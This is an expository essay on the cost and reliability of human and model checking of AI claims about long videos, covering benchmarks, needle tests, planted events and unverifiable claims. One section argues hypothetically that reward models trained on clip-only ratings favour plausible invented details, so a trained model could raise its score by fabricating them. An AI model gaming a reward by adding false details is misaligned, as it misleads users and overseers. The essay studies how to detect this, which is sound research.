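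People can save much more by watching only the footage that a model selects. In *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026), three workers compared each of 152 pairs of answers about video collections lasting around 100 hours. A model had already picked out the key moments, and the interface highlighted the differences between the answers. The work took 87 hours and cost about $4.70 per pair, compared with about $0.50 for the project's automated checks.

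Islam and Song's figures are less discouraging than their conclusion that human judgement doesn't scale to long video, at least when workers don't have to find the evidence themselves. The workers agreed with the intended answer 93.0% of the time and spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement. If three workers at the same wage had watched an entire 100-hour collection for a single pair, it would have cost about $2,470.

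## What do annotators check when they do not watch everything?

PlaylistEval's workers could judge answers about 100 hours of video because a model had already picked out the footage. Other projects save watching time by checking either a small sample of the data, a few clips per question, or a model's draft. Some have a second model make the judgment. Which errors get through depends on the method.

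### Watching a small sample in full

*InfiniBench* (Ataallah, Gou and colleagues, 2024) has 108,221 questions about 1,219 films and television episodes, most of them written by GPT-4o from transcripts and plot summaries. Nine annotators checked a random 2.5% of the data. They read the questions about a video, watched all of it, and then judged whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Each video had about 80 questions and took 3 to 4 hours to check. At that rate, the 2,310 checked questions represent about 29 videos and 100 hours of work, and checking every video would take around 4,000 hours.

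| What the questions ask about | Questions checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Links between events | 621 | 97.4% |
| Film spoilers | 43 | 95.3% |
| Details that require understanding the plot | 600 | 92.6% |
| Order of events | 804 | 88.7% |
| Order of a character's actions | 193 | 88.1% |
| Order of scene locations | 24 | 87.5% |
| Order of a character's outfits | 25 | 80.0% |

Overall, 92% of the questions were correct. The rate was 88% for the four kinds of question about order and 95% for the other three. In one faulty question about an episode of *Friends*, the answer key has Chandler ordering a pizza before Dr. Burke tells Monica about his divorce, but the divorce conversation comes first. The gap may partly reflect how strictly annotators could judge, since an order is either right or wrong, while they can accept many accounts of how one event led to another. Figures for the smallest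 groups are also imprecise. For outfits, with 25 questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%.

Because the annotators watched whole videos, they could catch any kind of error, including an answer contradicted by an event an hour later in the video, but only in the sampled answers. If 8% of the unchecked answers are also wrong, about 7,000 faulty answers remain, and nobody knows which ones they are. A developer can use a sample to estimate how often a model's claims are false, but this doesn't show a user whether a particular claim is true.

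### Watching the clips that a model selects

Full viewing is even less practical for the week-long first-person recordings used in *EGOMEMREASON* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark has 500 multiple-choice questions, such as where someone usually uses their phone. The average question depends on 5.1 separate pieces of footage and reaches back 25.9 hours. AI models wrote the questions and selected supporting clips, and six annotators then spent about 20 minutes on each question.

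The instructions required annotators to watch the footage from the moment the question is asked and at least one supporting clip. They could open more clips, but the minimum was about a fifth of the evidence for an average question. Annotators can catch a bad description from one clip, for example if the model puts a bowl in the sink when it was on the counter, but they can't tell from that clip whether the same bowl was somewhere else on another day.

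The researchers therefore added a second check, in which an auditor reviewed the person's full recording and answered the question before looking at the key. They list four problems that this could reveal and the clips could not:

- Footage that the model hadn't selected supports a different answer.
- A supposedly wrong option was true at some other time.
- The answer becomes certain only after the moment when the question is asked.
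- The same object, place or activity recurs, so the question is ambiguous.

Suppose a question asks which food someone has eaten at a particular table, and the answer key says noodles. A clip of the person eating noodles there proves that noodles is a correct answer, but soup would also be correct if they had eaten it there two days earlier.

The second check takes less work than it seems to, because the recordings come from only six people. Each person's recordings yield about 83 finished questions, so an auditor who gets to know one person's week can use that knowledge many times. Only 15% of the candidate questions passed the automatic filters and human checks. That figure combines all the stages, so it doesn't show how many faults auditors found only in the full recordings.

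### Correcting a model's draft

X-Stream is a benchmark about several simultaneous videos, each 5 to 30 minutes long. Annotators received each question with a time, an answer and an explanation already filled in. They looked at the relevant part of the videos and either approved the draft or chose the type of error.

Sun and colleagues report that 25.6% of the drafts in their evaluation set needed correction, even though they had already passed automatic tests. In one of these tests, a strong model had to answer the question correctly from the clipped footage. About 65% of the errors were in the question (roughly 17% of all drafts), 22% in the answer (roughly 6%) and 13% in the timestamp (roughly 3%).

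Reviewers can often spot a duplicated or nonsensical question from the text alone, but a believable wrong answer is harder to notice, especially when it is already filled in. The comparison of interval markings in RVG-Bench suggested that reviewers tend to accept proposals they wouldn't have made themselves. Accuracy after correction was 94.5%, so about one item in 18 was still wrong. If all of those were drafts the reviewers had approved, about 31% of the drafts were faulty to begin with.

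To avoid this influence, Cui, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present*, had annotators watch each video up to the moment when the question is asked and work out an answer before looking at the model's. A second person repeated the check without seeing the first decision, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The team removed uncertain cases instead of going with the majority. They also removed any question that could be answered from either of two separate sets of clips.

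This is close to full viewing, and it was practical partly because the videos average about 18 minutes. It also works only because the questions concern what has happened so far. To check a claim about the whole recording, annotators would have to watch the rest.

### Letting another model decide

THG-Omni, a method for training models to reason about people in videos, uses a model for most of the checking. Qwen3-VL first writes claims about what each person does, feels or intends, and when. A second model, HumanOmniV2, then compares each claim with the video and sound and marks it as supported, unsupported or uncertain. The 5,784 training questions come only from supported claims.

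*THG-Omni* (Dang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes these verdicts as "model-based assessments rather than human-confirmed labels". People did inspect output from the development stage, before the large-scale work began, checking whether each claim was attached to the right person, covered the right period and had visible support.

A second model can catch the first model's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. If both miss a brief gesture or misread the same expression, the false claim passes. In the same paper, HumanOmniV2 correctly answered only 51.6% of the questions about social reasoning and 53.8% of those about deception. Choosing an answer is a different task from checking a claim, but these scores are a reason to doubt the model's checks of claims about feelings and intentions.

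The training questions also include no deliberately false claims. Dang and colleagues tried pairing each claim with a negated version, but some negations were recognizable from their wording and others could be as true as the original. They dropped the idea and discarded rejected claims altogether. This avoids teaching the model to spot negations by their wording, but any false claim that passes the check enters the training data as true.

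### Checking the rest of the video

Annotators who watch only a clip can confirm that something happened, but they can't rule out that other footage in the video contradicts the claim. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured part of this problem in *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* while building V-RAGBench, a benchmark for systems that find relevant footage before answering. It has 2,100 open questions about 216 first-person videos, each one to nine hours long. They wanted every question to depend on a single stretch of footage, so they first removed segments that looked like others in the same video.

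Automatic filters left 11,041 candidate questions that a model could answer from the intended clip. A program then found the ten most similar two-minute stretches elsewhere in the video, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to answer from those alone. It succeeded on 5,134 questions, or 46%. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, but a reviewer who saw only the intended clip could not have known that the answer was also available elsewhere.

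This filter discards a question only if the other footage leads to the same answer. If a man wears a black watch in the morning and a silver one in the afternoon, and the correct answer is listed as black, a model shown the afternoon footage will answer silver. The program marks that as wrong, so the ambiguous question stays in the benchmark.

The human audit could catch such cases because people judged whether each part of the video offered any answer. Annotators watched all 2,094 two-minute windows of the test videos, about 70 hours of footage. Two people independently judged each of 10,206 window-question pairs. For pairs outside the intended evidence, both found the question unanswerable 97.1% of the time.

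The 97.1% is a share of question-window combinations, so it does not mean that 97.1% of questions have unique evidence. If the audit covered all 300 test questions, there were about 34 combinations per question, and the remaining 2.9% averages about one extra window per question in which at least one annotator thought the question could be answered. Those windows may belong to a few questions or be spread over most of them. The audit also considered each window alone, so it would miss an answer that requires two windows together.

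In a separate check, two annotators saw 577 questions, each with its answer and intended clip. Both agreed that the clip supported the answer for 96.9% of them. So the evidence clips are mostly sound, and most other footage is irrelevant to any given question. Other footage would probably matter more for ordinary claims, because Lee and colleagues deliberately left out recurring events. For example, "She put the keys on the shelf" may be true at nine o'clock but not at noon.

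### How developers label preference data for video

The same substitutes for watching appear in training data, where they help determine which answers a model learns to prefer. No preference dataset from 2025 or 2026 seems to rely on people watching hour-long videos in full.

People labeled the pairs in MM-RLHF and the safety pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected for VideoRewardBench, which uses only short videos.

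Other projects automated the labels. Wei and colleagues used existing answer keys for their preference set, VUP-35K. SafeVid relied on text descriptions of the videos, so a mistake or omission in a description could pass straight into the training data.

Using text instead of the video is an older practice. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024), Ruohong Zhang, Liangke Gui and colleagues had a language model score answers against detailed captions, then trained a video model on the resulting preferences.

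*MovieRecapsQA*, a more recent benchmark by Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, uses a better text source for the same purpose. The researchers transcribed the voiceovers of YouTube recaps of 60 films. The films average 107 minutes, and the recaps retell each plot in about 11. A language model extracted short facts from the transcripts, about two per question. GPT-4.1 mini then scored each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing its claims with the facts and the subtitles. The researchers considered judging against the full video too expensive and imprecise, since the judge would first have to find the relevant part.

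The scores are meant for testing, but a reward model trained on similar scores would be unreliable on the same details. If an answer says that a character wore a green scarf, and neither the recap nor the subtitles mention it, the judge can't check whether the scarf appears in the video. It has to ignore the detail, penalize it or accept it.

Commercial models got higher factuality scores when they received the dialogue without the picture. Shaar and colleagues plausibly attribute this to poor visual understanding. The subtitles may also have contributed, because the judge had them too and could confirm an answer based on dialogue more easily than one that described what the camera showed.

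### How plausible detail can earn a higher score

Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers about a two-hour recording from a shop: "The man paid and left" and "The man paid, nodded to the cashier and left." The man never nodded. The rater has seen a clip of the payment but not of the man leaving, so both answers fit what the rater knows, and the second sounds as if its writer watched more closely.

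If a share *q* of raters prefer the detailed answer, the standard training rule for reward models is satisfied best when that answer's score is higher by

ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

With *q* at 70%, the detailed answer leads by 0.85 points. Now suppose that raters notice the false detail in a share *c* of cases and then always choose the plain answer. The share who prefer the detailed one becomes

*q* = 0.7 × (1 − *c*).

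| False details noticed | Raters who prefer the false answer | Lead of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 |
| 29% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 |

In this example, raters have to notice at least 29% of false details to stop the reward model from favoring them. That is easy for a short clip but may be hard for a long video, because to refute the claimed nod, a rater has to find the moment the man leaves and watch it closely.

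A true detail would get the same lead of 0.85 if raters liked it equally well. When raters notice no false details, their labels don't distinguish real nods from invented ones. A reward model can't learn the difference from such labels even if it receives the full video, though it may have learned something about it from other data. When developers then train another model to get higher scores from this reward model, it can easily do so by adding a believable nod, whether or not anyone nodded.

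For long video, this risk is an inference from how the training works, and no published study appears to have measured it. Wei and colleagues found that most open-source reward models chose the better answer less than 55% of the time on their benchmark, which includes long videos, when guessing would give 50%. They also found that training on preferences about text or images didn't carry over to video. These results show that the reward models often fail to pick the better answer, but not that plausible detail misleads them.

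Researchers could test this directly by giving the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, one that watches the whole video and one that sees only clips. They could then train a reward model on each group's labels and compare how the two models score answers with false details. Paying raters to watch whole videos would be expensive, but a few hundred pairs might be enough to show whether the two groups' preferences differ.

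Labels from an answer key avoid part of the problem, because the preferred answer has to match the key however convincing the alternative sounds. But the key usually covers only the final answer, and a correct answer can come with a false explanation, as in PsycheMME. A developer who rewards the whole response because its final choice is right also rewards the false explanation.

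## Can inserted events replace human checking?

An answer key takes less work to make when its author puts the evidence into the video. A researcher can insert a clip or image, called a needle, into a longer host video at a recorded time, then write questions about the needle without watching the rest. *Needle In A Video Haystack* (2024) turned this idea into VideoNIAH, a method for producing large numbers of test questions for AI models. Researchers can also use inserted events to measure how much human raters miss.

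### From insertion to question

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a host video of the length to be tested.
2. Choose a needle that doesn't resemble anything in the host. VideoNIAH discards needles that do.
3. Insert the needle and record when it starts and ends. A spliced-in 6-second clip moves everything after it by 6 seconds, so any existing timestamps need correcting.
4. Use fixed rules to turn the record into questions, right answers and wrong options.

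Suppose the host video is an hour-long documentary about rivers. The researcher inserts three 6-second clips of a man folding blue paper, and puts an 8-second clip of a woman lighting a candle between the second and the third.

| Kind | True claim | False claim | What the host must not contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A woman lights a candle | A woman plays a violin | A woman playing a violin |
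| Order | The second folding comes before the candle | The candle comes before the second folding | Other foldings or candles |
| Count | A man folds blue paper exactly three times | He folds it exactly four times | Other foldings |
| Duration | The folding lasts 18 seconds in total | It lasts 30 seconds in total | Other foldings |
| Absence | Nobody plays a violin | Nobody lights a candle | Anyone playing a violin |

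The record alone proves that a woman lights a candle and refutes the claim that nobody does. All the other claims in the table also depend on what the documentary already contained. If someone on a riverbank plays a violin in minute 43, the supposedly true absence claim is false. An ordinary question can have the same weakness. Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025), a needle benchmark, includes the question "What mode of transportation is shown in the video?", which has a single right answer only if the host video shows no other vehicle.

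*AVOC* (2026) writes a random six-digit number on one frame of a long video, or has a synthetic voice read it aloud. The host video is very unlikely to contain a particular number by chance, so a researcher can safely claim, without searching the video, that a number that wasn't inserted never appears. Before making the same claim about an ordinary event, a person or program has to search the host. One careful viewing by a person could support hundreds of questions, but it is still human checking.

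### Early tests and later scores

*Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration that Google gave with Gemini 1.5 in 2024. One frame of a long video carried a line of text giving a secret word, and the model had to report the word. The demonstration had only one test case. Another early test, for the model LongVA, used five questions about inserted images. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025) reused those questions in a three-hour video. With only five questions, one failure at a given position lowers accuracy there by 20 percentage points.

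VNBench, the benchmark built with VideoNIAH, is much larger, with 1,350 multiple-choice questions about finding, ordering and counting needles, such as a written name or a picture of a fruit, in videos lasting from 10 seconds to three minutes. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *NeMo* that Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on it at every video length.

Finding a single image soon became too easy to distinguish between strong models. *VideoChat-Flash* (2025) noted that many models already scored over 99%. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 100% for videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% for videos of about two hours. The needle frame in that test was chosen to stand out.

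Such a test can still expose a model that never receives most of the video. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) replaced one frame of a long video with an image. The small model InternVL3.5-2B received only 144 evenly spaced frames, so as the videos got longer, those frames included the inserted image less often and the model missed it more often. The test counted only images that the model could answer questions about when it saw them alone, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to find the image rather than failed to read it. There were about 33 inserted images for each video length, so each one changed the score by about 3 points.

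TimeScope replaced still images with clips of 5 to 10 seconds, in hosts lasting from one minute to eight hours. It has three tasks:

- Answering a question about one clip, where a single relevant frame is enough.
- Reporting two to four "secret words" from different clips in the order they appeared.
- Following movement within a clip, for example by counting how often a man swings an axe.

Hugging Face found in 2025 that only Gemini 2.5 Pro kept strong accuracy on videos longer than an hour. Software developer Simon Willison describes a chart from the test that shows the model staying near 100% up to 20 minutes. The Qwen 2.5-VL models were good at ordering the words but weaker at following movement, so one overall score can hide very different abilities.

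### The problem of foreign needles

A picture of a fruit in the middle of a crime film is easy to notice because nothing around it looks similar. A model can find it by looking for the odd frame out. That method wouldn't help it find one customer among many paying in cash, so high scores on inserted events may be a poor measure of how well a model finds natural events.

Wu and colleagues tested this with collections of ordinary photographs instead of video. One question was "For the image containing a truck, is there a dog?" Only one photograph shows a truck, but some others show dogs, so the model can't just look for any dog. Accuracy was up to 40% lower than on questions that needed no search, even though models were nearly perfect at finding overlaid text. Accuracy also fell by up to 25% when the relevant photograph was in an unfavorable position in the sequence.

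The contrast is even sharper for brief natural events. In *Moment-Video*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of questions correctly for videos of 5 to 10 seconds, but 4.8% for videos of three minutes or more. Seed 2.0 Pro also scored 4.8% on the longest videos, and Qwen3.5-27B scored zero. One correct answer out of 21 would give 4.8%, so the exact figures mean little. The results also aren't directly comparable with needle tests, because a half-second movement is harder to interpret than a still image, and the models failed most of the questions about very short videos too. Still, finding an inserted picture in a two-hour video doesn't show that a model will catch a nod in a three-minute one.

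### Needles from related footage

Hu and colleagues respond to this objection by taking the needle and its surroundings from the same source. Their benchmark, NeMoBench, uses programs from the broadcaster Phoenix TV. GPT-4o describes a scene or an object in a short clip. Software then joins the clip to many others from the same source, leaving out any whose automatic labels include the target object. The resulting montage has a consistent style and similar people and places. The model being tested has to say when the described scene or object appears, and a question can have several needles.

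The needles average 3.3 seconds. The table shows the share that people and two models located with a temporal overlap of at least 0.7.

| | Short montages (26 seconds on average) | Medium (5 minutes) | Long (30 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.0% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.3% | 56.9% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Gemini received one frame per second. GPT-4o received at most 160 frames, or one every 11 seconds in an average long montage, so a typical needle had only about a 30% chance of appearing in any of them. Both models are old, so their scores are more useful for understanding the test than for judging current AI.

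The results show that a needle test can be hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from related footage. NeMoBench also replaced multiple choice with exact times, which are harder to give. Input format strongly affected scores too, with GPT-4o's score for objects in short montages rising from 31.6% to 64.1% when each frame came with its own timestamp. Researchers could isolate the effect of a clip's oddness by inserting related and unrelated clips into the same videos and asking the same kind of question about both.

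Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a montage lacks the continuity of a real long video. A man who picks up a bag in one clip doesn't carry it through the next, so the test can't include claims about what he later did with it.

*VideoAtlas* (2026) joins several whole benchmark videos into a 10-hour recording and asks an existing question about one of them. The events and the question are natural, although the rest of the recording is unrelated. But a question that had one answer in its original video, such as "What color is the car?", may have several in the 10-hour recording.

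### Questions that combine needles

A second reply is to design tests that require more than finding one needle. VideoChat-Flash inserts a chain of images into a video. The model is given the starting point, must follow the chain to the right needle, and then answers a question about it. *Two Causally Related Needles in a Video Haystack* uses questions that require finding both a cause and its effect in two separate places in a long video.

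Extra needles usually make a test harder. In NeMoBench's medium montages, GPT-4o located 36.5% of objects with one needle and 17.4% with several. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did slightly better on scenes in long montages with several needles (56.2%) than with one (51.5%).

Combining needles tests memory and reasoning, but the original objection still applies. A model that can spot one foreign image by its oddness can probably spot four, and then it only has to reason about those four frames. To check a claim about natural events, the model has to work out which footage matters without that help.

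### Do needle scores predict other scores?

Models that do well on NeMoBench also tend to do well on natural questions. Hu and colleagues report correlations from 0.78 with Video-MME to 0.998 with MLVU, another long-video benchmark, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The reported *p*-values imply that the first correlation is based on only eight models and the second on only three. With eight models, a correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. The needle scores also come from the short montages, so they don't directly measure performance on hour-long video. VideoNIAH's correlations with natural benchmarks are no stronger as evidence, because they are based on six versions of a single model.

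Even a high correlation would only help to rank models. The two sets of scores would correlate perfectly if every model scored 30 points higher on needles than on natural questions.

### The checking that remains

Inserting events reduces human work but does not eliminate it. Hu and colleagues had seven annotators write 144 questions from scratch, which took 15.9 hours. Checking 144 automatically generated questions took 3.5 hours. Of the generated questions, 82.5% needed no correction, compared with 91.0% of those written by people.

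Generating questions saves a smaller share of people's time when videos are long. Writing a question from scratch takes three viewings: one to write it, one to mark the answer and one for a second person to check both. A generated question still needs the last viewing. When watching takes up nearly all the time, the saving falls toward two thirds, and the time needed for the remaining viewing grows with the length of the video.

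Skipping human checking may be acceptable for comparing models. On the full NeMoBench set of 31,378 unchecked questions, the commercial models ranked in the same order as on the 2,053 checked ones, and the other models moved by only one or two places.

Inserted events can help measure how far to trust a person who checks claims about a video, but they don't establish whether a claim about an unedited recording is true. For example, if a model reports that a man left before the alarm sounded, inserting a candle into the footage won't show whether he did.

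### Planting events to test raters

Suppose a rater is searching many hours of security footage for each time a stockroom door opens. A researcher inserts 20 extra openings without telling the rater which ones they are. The rater reports 15 of them, so the estimated recall *r* is 75%. If the rater also reports six real openings, the footage probably contains about eight real openings in total (6 / 0.75).

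The same estimate shows how much to trust a report that nothing happened. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone watches, that a recording contains a real opening. If the rater reports nothing, the chance that there was one after all is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 75%, this is 0.025/0.925, or about 2.7%. In 1,000 such recordings, 100 contain an opening, and the rater misses 25 of them. The rater also reports nothing for the 900 without an opening, so 25 of the 925 recordings with no reported opening do contain one. This assumes the rater never reports an opening that didn't happen, which planted events can't test.

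Twenty planted events give only a rough estimate of recall. Finding 15 of them is consistent with a true recall of about 53% to 89%. The next table shows how the result changes.

| Recall for real events | Chance of a missed event if *p* is 10% | If *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.3% | 38% |
| 53% | 5.0% | 32% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 89% | 1.2% | 10% |

Narrowing the margin of error to plus or minus 5 points would take nearly 300 planted events. The researcher can put these in footage that raters have to review anyway, so they don't require 300 extra hours of watching. But planting many in each hour would teach raters to expect frequent events. People search differently when targets are rare, so the measured recall would overstate recall on quiet footage.

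Planted events can also show whether two raters make the same mistakes. If each finds 15 of the 20 and their misses are independent, they should miss about one event in common. If both then report nothing, the chance of a real opening is about 0.7%. If they instead miss four in common, the chance is 2.2%, and the second rater has added very little.

Airport baggage screening already uses this method, where it is called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a fictitious weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Crowdsourcing projects often mix in questions with known answers to test raters in a similar way. In the 2016 household-video experiment, repeating questions whose answer was known to be "yes" improved recall, so planted events may make raters more attentive as well as measure their performance.

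NeMoBench's human scores give some idea of how well people find events in long footage. The experts located 82% of needles in the long montages, and about 85% when the required overlap was loosened to 0.5. Some of the misses may be errors in the marked times, since a second makes a large difference to a 3-second clip. The experts had a description of each needle, so a rater told only to report anything unusual might do worse. The sample was also small, with about 30 questions on long montages if its mix matched the full benchmark's.

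The calculation assumes that planted and real events are equally noticeable. If visible cuts make the planted openings easier to spot, the rater might find 75% of them but only 40% of the real ones. The true chance of a missed event would then be 6.3% instead of 2.7%. With a fixed camera, the researcher could insert openings recorded by the same camera on another day, matching the lighting and the people in view. An employee could also open the door at a recorded time, which would avoid cuts.

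The researcher can test part of this assumption by showing other raters a mixture of planted and real openings and asking which are which. If half are planted and the raters are right only about half the time, the editing isn't making the planted ones recognizable. The planted openings should also resemble the real ones in length and distance from the camera, because the chance of noticing a 10-second opening in the foreground is a poor estimate of the chance of noticing a 2-second one at the back of the shop.

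## Are there claims no affordable rater can verify?

Planted events can show how much raters miss, but only in footage that somebody watches. There is a more basic objection to human checking, which starts from the cost of watching:

1. Some claims depend on an entire recording, such as "nobody opened the stockroom door this month".
2. People need real time to watch a recording, and they miss brief events if they skim.
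3. Every project has a limited budget.
4. So some claims will go unchecked, and a model can get those wrong without anyone noticing.

The argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a model can write claims about footage much faster than people can watch it.

The conclusion follows, but it only says that every budget leaves some claims unchecked. It doesn't say that there are claims no budget could cover. People who make this argument may mean any of three things:

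- No person could verify the claim, even with unlimited time.
- A person could verify it, but nobody would pay that much for a single claim.
- Checking one such claim is affordable, but checking all the claims needed to train a model isn't.

A training set may be too expensive to check by hand even if a person could verify every claim in it. Showing that any single claim is beyond human ability therefore needs separate evidence.

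### A month of someone's life

*EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest test that people have passed, a benchmark of first-person recordings. Twenty people recorded parts of their daily lives over periods of 20 to 120 days. "Month-long" refers to the period covered, and the plan was to record about half an hour a day. The benchmark has 301 hours of video, an average of 15 hours per person, with individual totals from 1.7 to 45 hours. One person who recorded over 120 days contributed 26 hours, about 1% of that time.

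Three trained annotators, none of whom had written the questions, each answered all 1,443 four-option questions. They watched the full recordings first, had unlimited time and could rewatch any part. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the annotators took or whether they sped up the video. Watching every recording once at normal speed would take each annotator 301 hours.

The annotators' accuracy was 95.1% over all questions and 94.2% when the 14 question types are weighted equally (the macro average). The table shows the question types closest to the claims that people call uncheckable.

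| Type of question | Questions | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring habits over weeks | 138 | 97.8% |
| Ordering events | 127 | 95.3% |
| Counting objects across the full video | 57 | 94.7% |
| Counting events across days or weeks | 125 | 94.4% |
| Relating views from different positions or days | 30 | 93.3% |

With an average accuracy of 95.1%, the three annotators should have agreed more often than their Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 indicates. At that accuracy, pairs of annotators can disagree on at most 9.8% of the questions on average, so kappa would be at least 0.87 if the four answer letters are about equally common. A kappa of 0.78 implies disagreement on about 16.5%.

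Chen and colleagues describe the published accuracy as the mean of the three annotators' scores, but it may be the score of their majority answer. That would explain why all 14 accuracies correspond to whole numbers of questions, such as 118 out of 125, which an average of three people's scores often wouldn't. If it is the majority score, the annotators individually averaged at most 92%, which is still very good for questions about weeks of someone's life.

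The result shows that people can count and order events across many hours of footage. But as with other benchmarks, providing answer options and removing unclear questions probably made the task easier than judging a single claim unaided.

### Where people fail

People did far worse on *HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026), a set of questions about surgical videos. They correctly answered 35% of the questions about combining events and 40% of those about durations. Both types of question require following foreign objects over long periods. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, so the true rates could be as low as 15% or as high as about 60%.

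The researchers had avoided this difficulty when they made the benchmark by having annotators establish which object was which throughout the recording, rather than asking clinicians to answer long-range questions directly from the video. A person who can't answer such a question by watching may be able to answer it from a careful record of what each object did.

Claims about surgical staples are better candidates for being impossible to verify, because staples can be too small and numerous for annotators to label reliably one by one. But this difficulty comes from what the camera shows, so shortening the video wouldn't remove it.

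Recognizing one person across weeks can fail for the same reason. Suppose the claim is "the man who brought the parcel on 3 May came back on 24 May". Two short clips may be enough to check this if the camera shows his face clearly on both days, but if it shows only a hood from behind, nobody can verify the claim, however long they watch. We can learn little from EgoMonth about how well people do this, because the researchers blurred bystanders' faces.

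Comparisons between distant parts of a video are weaker candidates for claims that no affordable rater can verify. A rater with time stamps can check "the kitchen was tidier on day 30 than on day 3" from a few seconds of each day. The claim "the kitchen was tidier on day 30 than on any other day" is much harder to check because it involves every day in the recording.

No single person could check some claims about very large video collections. Watching a year of footage from 100 cameras would take 876,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. A large team could still check such claims if the work can be divided.

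### Dividing the footage among many viewers

In *Glance*, Lasecki, Jung and colleagues (2014) cut an hour of a US presidential debate into 60 one-minute clips. About 50 online workers watched them at double speed and marked every time the candidates made eye contact. They finished 48 of the clips within five minutes. One person would have needed 24 minutes just to play those 48 clips at the same speed.

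Splitting the video shortened the wait but didn't reduce the total work. In a separate trial, workers took an average of 60 seconds to mark a 30-second clip, so an hour of video took about two hours of labor. At $0.15 per clip, covering an hour once costs $18, and having five workers mark every clip costs $90. When workers only had to say whether an event occurred, they took 8.7 seconds per clip. They saved time by stopping as soon as they saw the event, so most of that saving would disappear if the event never happened.

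Claims that something never happened are easy to divide among viewers. If an hour of video is split into 60 clips and nobody opens the door in any of them, nobody opened it during that hour. Counts of events can also be added across clips, as long as the clips overlap slightly so that someone sees any event that crosses a cut. Viewers still miss things, though. Lasecki and colleagues report that in a 20-minute video of a couple on a date, workers found all 13 times someone checked a phone but only 64.6% of the 87 nods.

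Counting different people is much harder to divide among viewers. If ten viewers each watch one day of footage and each report three visitors, the total could be from 3 to 30 different people, and no viewer who has seen only one day can tell which. Lasecki and colleagues didn't test identity tracking, and they considered the general problem of needing information from earlier clips beyond the scope of their work.

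In *CrowdMOT*, Anjum, Lin and Gurari (2020) measured what goes wrong in this situation, using 20 videos of pedestrians or living cells, each 20 to 72 seconds long. In one version of the task, each worker marked everything in a short segment, and a program joined the segments. In the other, each worker followed one object through the whole video.

| | Everything in one segment | One object throughout |
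|---|---|---|
| Frames where the marked box overlapped the object | 57% | 96% |
| Working time | 1,220 minutes | 1,627 minutes |
| Cost | $130.50 | $136.50 |

Workers often skipped objects in their segment or started marking them late, so some of the difference in accuracy is unrelated to identity. But the program also sometimes treated one object as two when consecutive workers had drawn its box differently.

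Tracking each visitor through a month of security footage would mean watching the whole month once per visitor. It would be cheaper for each viewer to watch one day and save a clear picture of every visitor, and for one person to then sort the pictures by person. Ten viewers who each saw three visitors would produce only 30 pictures. This works if the faces are visible, but not for a visitor whose hood hides his face.

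### The price of a single claim

By the earlier cost formula, three raters at $18 an hour would cost about $810 to check one claim against the 15 hours of video from an average EgoMonth participant. For a camera that ran continuously for 30 days, they would cost nearly $39,000. A lawyer might pay that if a case depended on the claim, but a homeowner asking about the dog on the couch wouldn't. So some claims are too expensive to check one at a time, but how many depends on what the answer is worth.

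*Towards Multimodal Lifelong Understanding* (2026) has the clearest example of researchers giving up. They gathered 140 match videos, totaling 236 hours, from a professional athlete's 19-year career and tried to write ten questions with verified answers. Even with software that did part of the work, they found the cost "nearly prohibitive" because annotators still had to check the evidence exhaustively by hand, so they left the collection out of their dataset.

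The small number of questions probably explains much of that cost. There were ten questions about 236 hours of footage, or 23.6 hours per question. EgoMonth has 1,443 questions about 301 hours, or 12.5 minutes per question. If three annotators paid $18 an hour each watched all of it once, the cost would be about $11 per question. The athlete's matches might also have become affordable with a thousand questions, but someone with only one question can't split the cost this way. To answer a thousand questions, the annotators would also have needed good notes. EgoMonth's question writers made such notes by first going through each person's recordings and marking important events, routines and the states of objects.

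Other records can make even a single claim quick to check. News reports and match statistics directed annotators to the right segments of the athlete's videos, which sped up their work considerably. The researchers saw this as a problem because AI models with web search could answer nearly all the questions without the video. That makes the questions a poor test of vision, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. If the stockroom door has a working sensor, a rater could use its log to settle the claim that nobody opened the door all month.

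### Changing the claim

A small change in wording can make a claim much faster to check. Suppose a model says that a man ate breakfast at the kitchen table on exactly 97 of 120 days. A rater has to check every breakfast. If the model instead says that he usually ate there, the rater can check 20 days chosen at random. If he ate at the table on 18 of them, we can be 95% confident that he did so on at least about 72% of the 120 days.

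Vague claims need more rewriting. To check "Nothing unusual happened this month", a rater has to watch all the footage from every camera, and two raters may disagree about what counts as unusual. If the claim is "Nobody used the back door between midnight and six", the rater only has to watch a quarter of the footage from one camera. Limiting the claim to one night reduces the viewing to six hours.

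The narrower claim may be more useful to the person who asked, but checking it doesn't verify the original, because someone could have broken a window at noon. A rater who has checked only the back door should mark the original sentence as unverified.

### Annotation as a bottleneck

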